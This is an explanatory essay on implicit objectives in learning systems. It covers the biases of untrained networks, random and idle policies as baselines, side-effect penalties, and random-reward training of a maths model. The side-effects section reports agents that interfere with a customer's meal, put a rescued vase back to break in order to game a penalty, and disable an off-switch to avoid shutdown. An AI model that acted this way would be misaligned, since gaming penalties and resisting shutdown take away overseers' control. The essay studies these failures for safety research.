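$$-\log_2 P(f\mid D)=-\log_2 P(D\mid f)\;-\;\log_2 P(f)\;+\;\text{constant}.$$

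The first term on the right measures how badly the rule fits the data. The second is a penalty that does not depend on the data and is larger for rules that were less probable to begin with. A learner that picks the most probable rule given the data therefore minimises the sum of misfit and penalty. All four oatmeal rules fit perfectly, so the learner's choice among them depends only on the penalty. If the prior makes NN eight times as probable as NT, NT's penalty is 3 bits larger.

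One much-studied prior makes P(f) proportional to 2 to the power −K(f), where K(f), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. The penalty is then K(f). Goldblum and colleagues used a rougher version to fit curves with a high-degree polynomial. Their penalty grew steeply with the power of x, so the curve used high powers only when it needed them to fit the data. The penalized polynomial did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and as an unpenalized high-degree one when data were plentiful.

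For numerical weights, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂². If we add λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error in the equation above, the best weights are

$$(w_1,w_2)=\frac{5}{5+\lambda}\,(1,2),$$

which approach (1, 2) as λ shrinks. Gradient descent from zero therefore gives the answer that a vanishingly small penalty would have given. Adding a penalty to a loss is called regularisation, and *implicit regularisation* is a similar effect that comes from the training procedure itself.

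Most penalties can also be translated back into a prior. A prior that gives every answer equal probability corresponds to a constant penalty, which ranks no answer above another, just as a constant reward favours no policy.

A simple criterion may not describe everything that gradient descent does in larger models. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite two results that differ on this point. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that, for two classes that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin on either side, a simple criterion that someone could have written down. But Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that explicit penalties alone cannot capture the regularisation that gradient-based training produces. If they are right, some biases influence a learner without matching any simple term in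 a loss.

### Preferences before training

Untrained neural networks with random weights already prefer some answers to others. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved this for the perceptron, one of the simplest networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is above zero. If it has n inputs and its weights are drawn at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, then the number of possible input combinations that get the answer 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

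The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Take two weights of sizes 2 and 1. If both are positive, the inputs 10, 01 and 11 all give 1, so t = 3. The weights (2, −1) give t = 2, (−2, 1) give t = 1, and (−2, −1) give t = 0. The four sign patterns are equally likely and each produces a different t. Mingard and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of weights.

Equal weighting of rules excludes this neutrality about numbers. A random perceptron with three inputs gives the all-N rule a probability of 1/8, while equal weighting gives it 1/256. With seven inputs, the probabilities are 1/128 and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In the oatmeal question, the labels for 100, 010 and 001 are all N, so none of a perceptron's weights can be positive, and it must label 110 and 111 as N too.

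Mingard and colleagues also drew 100 million random perceptrons with seven inputs. Some functions came up many orders of magnitude more often than others, and functions that were hard to compress were rare. A network with a hidden layer showed a stronger bias. The result depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs get opposite answers, so a perceptron always answers 1 for exactly half of the inputs. Adding layers soon restored the preference for functions that give most inputs the same answer.

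A later experiment by Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested how much such a preference matters for learning. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 labels perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

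They then weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of the starting weights. The weakened networks still fitted the training labels, but made many more errors on unseen inputs when the target function was simple. All the networks did badly when it was very complex. They estimated that the weakened networks still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. That bias was too weak to favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the prior probability of each function falls about as fast, the complex functions are together more probable than the simple ones.

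### Language models with random weights

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same tendency in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, before any training. They had randomly initialised copies generate a million binary sequences of length ten. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Simpler sequences came up far more often, and probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity. The untrained networks could also complete simple sequences better than chance.

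Untrained GPT-2 models showed only a tiny preference for simplicity in sequences of 100 symbols. Across 100,000 samples, their sequences had an average complexity of about 98.00, compared with 98.36 for uniformly random sequences. The sample was large enough to rule out chance, but most of a finished model's preference for simplicity comes from training. The trained versions averaged between 46 and 61, depending on their size.

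Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked which parts of a network are responsible for its built-in preference. They gave small networks random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. Smooth pictures count as simple and finely detailed ones as complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that make up the picture, the order of the polynomials that approximate it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

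The complexity of the pictures depended heavily on the *activation function*, which each unit applies to its total input. The popular ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, almost always produced simple pictures, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh or sine functions, deeper networks and larger weights produced much more complex pictures. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tended to make the pictures simpler, while multiplying internal signals together tended to make them more complex. The number of units in a layer made no difference. Changing the activation function in an untrained GPT-2 also changed how complex its sequences were.

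The preference for simple answers in neural networks comes from components that engineers have kept because they work, so not every neural network has it. Teney and colleagues suggest that these components became popular because they produce this preference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, and they call it "practically useless". It adds up sine waves of every frequency on the grid and starts with random strengths for all of them, so its untrained pictures look like white noise. After training on 40 per cent of the pixels in a photograph, it reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random.

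The equation with two weights suggests why. A simplified version of the network could have as many waves as pixels and adjust only the amount of each wave. The smallest change in the waves would then also be the smallest change in the picture, so gradient descent would correct the pixels in the training data and leave the rest at their random starting values. Such a network would have no preference among frequencies, but it would still have a preference for answers close to its starting picture.

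### Does the bias come from the architecture or the training?

Later work mostly confirms that untrained networks have preferences. The literature review in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats architecture and initialisation as sources of inductive bias. Researchers disagree more about whether simplicity is always useful and how much gradient descent adds.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the best activation function for each task. For images, it found functions almost identical to the standard ones. For tables of data, some numerical prediction tasks and certain arithmetic problems, it found functions that favour greater complexity and perform better. A bias that helps with one kind of problem can hurt with another, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

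Researchers dispute how much of a network's bias comes from gradient descent. To test this, they compare it with guess-and-check, a crude alternative that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If such networks predict new cases as well as those trained by gradient descent, the bias must come mainly from the architecture. Pakman and colleagues report that earlier tests gave conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein used guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples, and their networks predicted worse than trained ones. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used larger data sets and a method from physics that estimates how common different solutions are. In many of their models, the typical network that fitted well predicted about as well as a trained one or better.

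Pakman and colleagues tested networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. To estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The advantage of gradient-based learning generally shrank as the data grew, which could explain why the earlier tests disagreed. The networks were small and their weights unusual, so the result may not hold for large models. But even guess-and-check, which follows no gradient and has no update rule in the usual sense, strongly favors some of the answers that fit the training data over others.

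### Is a bias an objective?

There is a good case for counting a learner's bias as an objective. A bias ranks answers, and we can often write that ranking as a penalty in a loss. The simple rule "ends at the solution nearest the start" lets us predict the answer (3.4, 0.8) before running the program, whereas a utility function for a rock would only redescribe what the rock does.

Changing a learner's bias can also have the effect one would expect from changing its objective. In another experiment from *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a grey strip beside it. The networks had to predict a number proportional to the digit, but the shade of the strip nearly always matched that number too, so a network could do well in training by using either. The researchers kept the data and the written loss the same and varied a multiplier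 inside the networks that shifts their preferred complexity. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the strip, while those with a moderate preference for complexity were best at reading the digit.

However, a bias need not concern anything that happens in the world. A preference for smooth functions ranks mappings from inputs to outputs, regardless of how anyone uses the outputs. A bias also doesn't require any quantity to improve. An untrained GPT-2 favours repetitive text even though its weights never change.

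Biases and training objectives can also occur separately. The learner that picked uniformly among 2 × 10¹⁹ functions had a training objective, to fit 64 labels, but no preference among the functions that fit them. A random perceptron strongly favours some functions over others, even though it has no training objective. Teney and colleagues list the training objective as one source of inductive bias, along with the architecture and the optimisation method, which makes "bias" the broader term.

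A bias seems best described as an implicit objective only when it determines, during training, which of several equally good solutions the learner reaches. Even then, it is a weaker kind of objective than a quantity the learning rule steadily improves, since the norm in the two-weight example went up. It is also not a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the learner doesn't search through outcomes. But the CoinRun result suggests that a bias can influence which goal a trained system ends up with, if it ends up with one.

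## Is acting at random, or doing nothing, a neutral baseline?

An untrained policy has no training objective or update rule, so acting at random and doing nothing are the simplest candidates for "no objective". But there are several ways to act at random, and doing nothing is harder to define than it sounds.

### Three kinds of random policy

The uniform random policy picks an action at random at every step. Another way to act at random is to let a neural network with random weights choose the actions. A third is to draw a whole policy at random from the set of all policies, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls uniform policy sampling. This method picks one action at random for each situation, and the policy takes that same action whenever the situation recurs.

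Acting at random and doing nothing can lead to very different behavior. Suppose a robot stands in the first of eleven cells in a row, with a wall behind it and a goal in the last cell. It can move left or right, and moving into the wall leaves it where it is. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at each step, it always reaches the goal eventually, after 110 steps on average, whereas if it does nothing it stays in the first cell.

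A policy drawn at random from the set of all policies succeeds only if it has "right" in all ten cells before the goal, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the robot gets stuck at the first cell with a "left". It then either pushes against the wall forever or shuttles between two cells, like the boat in the gridworld race, although it did not learn this from a reward.

The simplest kind of random network multiplies the cell's number by one random weight for each action and picks the action with the larger result. The same weight gives the larger result in every cell, so the network always picks the same action. Half of these networks go straight to the goal in ten steps, and the other half never leave the first cell.

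In the first cell, all three methods move right with probability one half. After that, the uniform policy draws a new random action at each step. The sampled policy takes the same action each time it returns to a cell, with each cell's action chosen separately. The network makes related choices in different cells.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested random networks on standard control tasks. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Of 10,000 untrained networks with no hidden layer, more than 3 per cent solved the task. A fixed rule linking the pole's motion to the push can be enough, and a random network sometimes contains one. The probability that coin flips would match any particular rule for 200 steps is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, although other sequences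 of pushes would also keep the pole up.

The results depended on the design of the network. Many networks add an adjustable constant to each unit's input, and Oller and colleagues were surprised to find that leaving these constants out improved the scores. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the top 0.1% of networks with no hidden layer scored about −144 or better without the constants. With the constants, the equivalent cutoff was −200, the lowest possible score. So an untrained network's design already favors some behaviors over others, as the experiments on random perceptrons would suggest.

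Someone who draws 100 of the CartPole networks and keeps the best has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that solves the task. But picking the best requires the score, so the procedure has an objective even though none of the networks was trained.

### The list of actions

Uniform choice also depends on how the designer lists the actions. A robot that chooses uniformly among "left", "right" and "stay" stays put a third of the time. If the designer lists the same abilities as "move" and "stay", with a coin flip to settle the direction of each move, the robot stays put half the time.

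This is an old problem for the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint anywhere inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, and "at random" could mean any of them. The oatmeal learner had the same problem, since it could not be neutral about both the rules and the number of tasty bowls.

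Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that duplicate actions can change what an agent learns. They put an agent in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid, with a goal in the top left, and listed the action "Right" many times. With 35 copies, an agent choosing uniformly at random would move right about 92 per cent of the time and left less than 3 per cent. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. As the number of copies grew, the agent stopped finding the goal and stayed near its starting corner.

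Their remedy is to reward variety in where the actions lead, so that 35 ways of going right count as one. An agent trained this way reached the goal, but the remedy moves the problem from the list of actions to the description of states. If the state includes a record of the last button pressed, no two buttons lead to the same state, and the 35 ways of going right count separately again.

### Does the uniform policy maximise something?

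The *entropy* of a choice measures how unpredictable it is. If the options have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i} p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is largest, at ln n, when all n options are equally likely. Soft actor-critic and related methods add the policy's entropy to the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big)\right].$$

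Here α sets the weight given to variety. If the reward R is zero, every situation offers the same n actions, and the episode has a fixed length, then no policy can score more than α ln n at any step. The uniform random policy scores that much at every step, so it is the best policy for an objective that someone could write down and train on.

The match no longer holds once some situations offer more choices than others. Suppose a robot at a junction can enter either a dead end, where it will have no more choices, or a room, where it will always have two. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the room has a value of ln 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.93 and the dead end has a value of 0. The best policy weights each door by e^(γV), where V is the value of what is behind it, so the room gets a weight of 512 and the dead end gets 1. This policy enters the room with probability 512/513, while the uniform policy enters it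 with probability 1/2.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals act to maximise the entropy of their future actions. In its simulations, an agent moved through four rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and the agent died if it ran out. An agent that maximised the entropy of its future actions visited all four rooms, and when its energy was low it headed for food with almost no variation. An agent that maximised food spent most of its time beside one source. An agent that moved uniformly at random died before it had explored much of the space.

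The entropy maximiser ate without being told to because a dead agent has no more choices, which makes survival part of its implicit objective. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that can't observe everything, describes the same avoidance of terminal states. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also attributes the agents' goal-oriented behaviour to the long-term part of the objective, which limits their tendency to maximise entropy at each step.

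We could restore the match by changing the objective. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the entropy at each step removes the preference for situations with many choices. The reward for each step is then at most zero, and the uniform policy gets zero everywhere, including at dead ends. But we could make any policy optimal by penalising departures from it, so the new objective is as uninformative as the rock's utility function.

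The junction is a better test. If someone adds a dead end to the robot's surroundings, an entropy maximiser will learn to avoid it, but the uniform policy won't change. Its behaviour doesn't depend on what would increase entropy in the long run, even where it happens to be optimal. Maximum entropy therefore seems to describe the uniform policy rather than be its objective.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, reach a similar conclusion with a numerical version of Dennett's test. They measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by assuming that it acts uniformly at random. In one example, a piece of cheese lies to a mouse's left or right. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, while one that always heads for it, or always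 runs away from it, scores 0.69. The uniform random policy scores zero for every utility function.

That zero comes from using uniform choice as the baseline, so it also depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose a robot stays put half the time, goes left a quarter of the time and goes right a quarter of the time. If the listed actions are "move" and "stay", its choices are uniform and it scores zero. If they are "left", "right" and "stay", the same behaviour fits a weak preference for staying and scores about 0.06.

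The score also depends on what the utility function can refer to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, even one picked at random. They prefer utility functions that refer only to the effects of those actions.

### Random play as the zero point

Researchers who test agents on Atari video games usually report a score relative to random play and a human player:

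$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}.$$

The scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 per cent and the human gets 100. Several well-known trained agents scored far below zero in Skiing, a game about racing downhill through gates. These scores come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

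| Player | Score in Skiing |
|---|---|
| MEME, after 1 billion frames of play | −3,273 |
| Agent57, after 90 billion frames | −4,289 |
| Human | −4,337 |
| Ape-X | −10,790 |
| Random play | −17,098 |
| Agent57, after 1 billion frames | −25,261 |
| PPO | −29,926 |
| Dreamer | −29,965 |
| MuZero | −29,968 |
| R2D2 | −30,022 |

MuZero's normalised score was −100.9 per cent, about as far below random play as the human was above it. Yet the reward was correctly specified, because the game's score was exactly what the researchers wanted to raise. MEME learned from the same score and came within a point or two of the human record.

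*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the timing of the reward. Skiing gives the reward only at the end of the run, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which earlier moves lost it time. A discount factor of 0.99 makes this nearly impossible, because it shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.004 per cent of its size. Agent57 could use discount factors as high as 0.9999, which preserves about 90 per cent of the same reward. It was the first deep-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

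A score below random play can therefore come from a learner that failed to make progress on a good objective. Such a learner may settle into one bad habit, which the uniform policy can't do. The shortfall can also be smaller, as in Bowling, where Ape-X scored 18 and random play scored 23. Because the zero point depends on the list of actions, adding redundant actions could change every agent's percentage without changing how any of them plays.

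### When is random action safe?

Random action does little harm when the agent can undo its moves and has no resource that can run out. In the corridor, the uniform policy risks only a long wait. The random walker in the four rooms could also turn back, but it had to reach food before its energy ran out, and it rarely did.

Random action is also dangerous wherever a single wrong move cannot be undone, because an agent that keeps choosing at random will eventually make that move. If one move in four takes a robot off a narrow ledge, a robot moving at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of staying on for 20 steps.

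Marklund and colleagues have a theorem about uninformed policies, but whether random action is safe in a given case depends on what the actions can do. A program that types random letters has about a 1 in 309 million chance of spelling "delete" with its next six letters. If it instead picks at random from ten commands, one of which is "delete", the chance is one in ten.

### Three ways to do nothing

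Inaction seems safer, and researchers have used it to define *side effects*, the changes an agent causes that its task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its usual reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead measure changes in how well the agent could do on other, randomly generated reward functions. In both cases the designer still has to choose the baseline.

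The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With either of the measures above, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

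The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But in another test, a vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. These agents scored 0 or close to it, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

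In both tests, the agent did worse with a penalty meant to make it safer than with no penalty. The baseline had become part of the objective, and that objective was misspecified.

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives a penalty only once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every measure did well on both belts with this baseline.

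Comparing the agent's latest action only with skipping that action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. The remedy is to simulate both cases forward with no further action and compare the results, which requires a model of the world.

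Turner and colleagues' agent without such a model failed a test for this reason. In the test, the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose one of the other reward functions gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250 under that function. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch then. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore based on a difference of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give a difference of 250.

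Turner and colleagues explain that choosing a baseline also means assuming something about the world. Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that things were already arranged as the designer wants. Using inaction assumes that events already under way would arrange them that way. Using stepwise inaction assumes that other processes, including people, keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

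### A car in motion

Inaction and stepwise inaction both need an action that counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as one that has the same effect as turning the agent off for a step. Their gridworlds have such an action because the designers included it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on Turner and colleagues' method, also starts from a baseline action that someone chose in advance.

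For a car on the road, it isn't clear which action counts as doing nothing. The driving system could hold the wheel and the accelerator where they are, let go of both, or brake to a stop. "Doing nothing" could also mean that nobody ever switched the system on, in which case the car is still in the garage or a person is driving it. These options have quite different outcomes. For example, at 30 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that stops turning is about 1.5 metres off its line after one second.

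Krakovna and colleagues give a similar case as an objection to their own method. On a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill any coffee in the car, the method doesn't penalise the system for spilling it by driving badly. Almost any behaviour seems free of side effects when the baseline is a disaster.

They suggest following the road as a better baseline for the car, but say that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. A policy that follows the road must detect bends and correct the steering whenever the car drifts. A designer who chooses it as the baseline must already have decided that the car should stay on the road.

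## What does training do when the reward carries no information?

Random and idle policies involve no training. Another candidate for "no objective" keeps the training procedure but removes the information from the reward, for example by making it constant or by tossing a coin after every response. Neither reward ranks any policy above another, so the training objective is empty. Yet in 2025 a language model scored much higher on a standard mathematics test after training with coin-toss rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

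### Why coin tosses average out

Policy-gradient methods make rewarded responses more likely. If a model with policy π gives the response y and receives the reward r, the simplest version moves the parameters a small step along

$$g = r\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

where the gradient points in the direction that makes y more probable. Suppose that every response gets a reward of 1 with probability q, regardless of its content, and 0 otherwise. Because r doesn't depend on y, we can average the two factors separately:

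$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=q\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=q\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The middle step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The probabilities of all the responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero.

That result is about the average, and a single run can still move a long way. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and one parameter θ sets these probabilities through a logistic curve. A reward for A raises θ by 0.2 times the step size, and a reward for B lowers it by 0.8 times the step size. If a fair coin decides each reward, θ rises 40 per cent of the time, falls 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise stays the same. The average change, in units of the step size, is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0, but θ takes a random walk. After 400 steps of size 0.1, a typical run has moved θ up or down by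 about 0.57, which takes the probability of A to roughly 0.88 or 0.69.

The mean of those two numbers is 0.785, slightly less than 0.8. So even though θ has no preferred direction, the likely answer becomes slightly less probable on average and the unlikely one slightly more probable. If B is correct, accuracy rises slightly on average, even though the reward carries no information about which answer is correct.

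A constant reward also favors no response over another, but its effect depends on the algorithm and the constant. Under the simple rule, a reward that is always 0 never changes θ. A reward that is always 1 reinforces every response, and θ wanders more than it does with the coin.

Most modern methods remove this difference by comparing responses with each other. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*:

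$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},$$

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

Under GRPO, if four responses to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so a constant reward has no effect on the model. But if a fair coin decides each reward, all the rewards in a group of 16 agree only about once in 33,000 groups, so the model is updated on nearly every prompt.

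Coin tosses are the extreme case of an unreliable checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, describe reliability with a single number:

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a right answer misses it. A perfect checker has J = 1. A coin that pays out with probability q has ρ⁺ = q and ρ⁻ = 1 − q, so J = 0 for any q. The theory they report predicts slower learning as J shrinks, and aimless drift at zero. In one experiment they cover, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85 per cent when none were. With half of them reversed, it learned nothing.

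### Random rewards on a mathematics test

Against that background, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. The model wrote 16 responses to each training question. In the normal version of the experiment, a program rewarded responses whose final answer was correct. In another version, a fair coin toss decided whether each response received a reward of 1 or 0.

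Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training for 300 steps raised its score by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random rewards.

Random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually brought gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of 0.001, about 98 per cent of the groups contain no reward and so contribute nothing to training. With a probability of zero, the reward was constant and the model did not change.

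The result did not carry over to most other models. When Shao and colleagues ran the same training on Llama3 and OLMo2 models, random rewards helped little or not at all and sometimes made performance worse. A smaller Qwen model specialised in mathematics did improve, but more slowly.

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training with random rewards might have strengthened, and found one they call *code reasoning*. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with only 28.0 per cent for answers without it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 per cent.

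If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have produced roughly half of the gain, raising the score to about 59.5 per cent. The estimate is crude, because the model may have used code on the easier questions. But a direct test also supports the idea. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4 per cent.

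Strengthening a model's existing habits raises its score only if those habits help it answer correctly, and writing code would not help every model. One OLMo2 model wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers but was right less often when it did, and the Llama models wrote no code.

### How clipping could favour likely answers

Coin-toss rewards can strengthen an existing habit even though their average push is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO.

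GRPO collects a large batch of responses and then makes several updates from it, eight in this experiment. After the first update, the policy that is learning is no longer the one that wrote the responses. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO tries to raise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

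where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

When rewards are decided by coin toss, clipping pulls the policy back towards the old one. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, a positive advantage can't raise it further because the expression no longer grows with ρ, but a negative advantage still lowers it. If the probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent, only a positive advantage still has an effect, and it raises the probability. Between these limits, increases and decreases both count and cancel on average.

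Shao and colleagues argue that this pull is uneven. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down. But if it falls below 0.68, clipping pushes it back up. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping resists any rise above 0.024. They conjecture that, over many batches, probability concentrates on what the model was already likely to write.

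In the model with two answers, B's limits are 0.16 and 0.24, so clipping starts when A's probability rises to 0.84 or falls to 0.76. The parameter θ has to move 0.27 to reach the upper point but only 0.23 to reach the lower one, and the pull back just past the lower point is about a third stronger. Clipping therefore counters falls in A's probability more than rises, and θ drifts upwards on average. The resulting update is not the gradient of the expected reward, and neither is the shortened policy gradient that Nota and Thomas studied.

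To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the program, and they changed the batch sizes in two ways so that each batch produced only one update, which kept the two policies identical. Random rewards raised both accuracy and the use of code when clipping was on, but they found no robust improvement when it was removed.

The comparison is imperfect because the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. The runs with clipping switched off in the code made the full number of updates, and their scores varied widely, with some reaching high scores by chance. In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they put more weight on clipping and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

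### Had the model already seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the gains came from the choice of test. MATH-500 problems and their solutions have been online for years, so a model trained on web pages may have memorised them, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

When given the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked to continue it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.60 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.80 per cent. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the model, Qwen reconstructed none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly.

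Memorisation could explain why Qwen gained and Llama didn't, but so could greater mathematical skill. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions that take five or ten steps to work out. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

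The two tests differ in more than contamination. The answers to the arithmetic problems are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for coming close. Training may also have had no useful habit to strengthen, since writing imaginary code doesn't help much with a long calculation if the model can't do the arithmetic.

Shao and colleagues' own results showed signs of the same problem. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, most of the gain from uninformative and incorrect rewards disappeared. Each edition has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

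*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence by measuring *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The study used versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that were rewarded for wrong answers rather than at random. As training went on, perplexity fell for the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose for the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that training had opened a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

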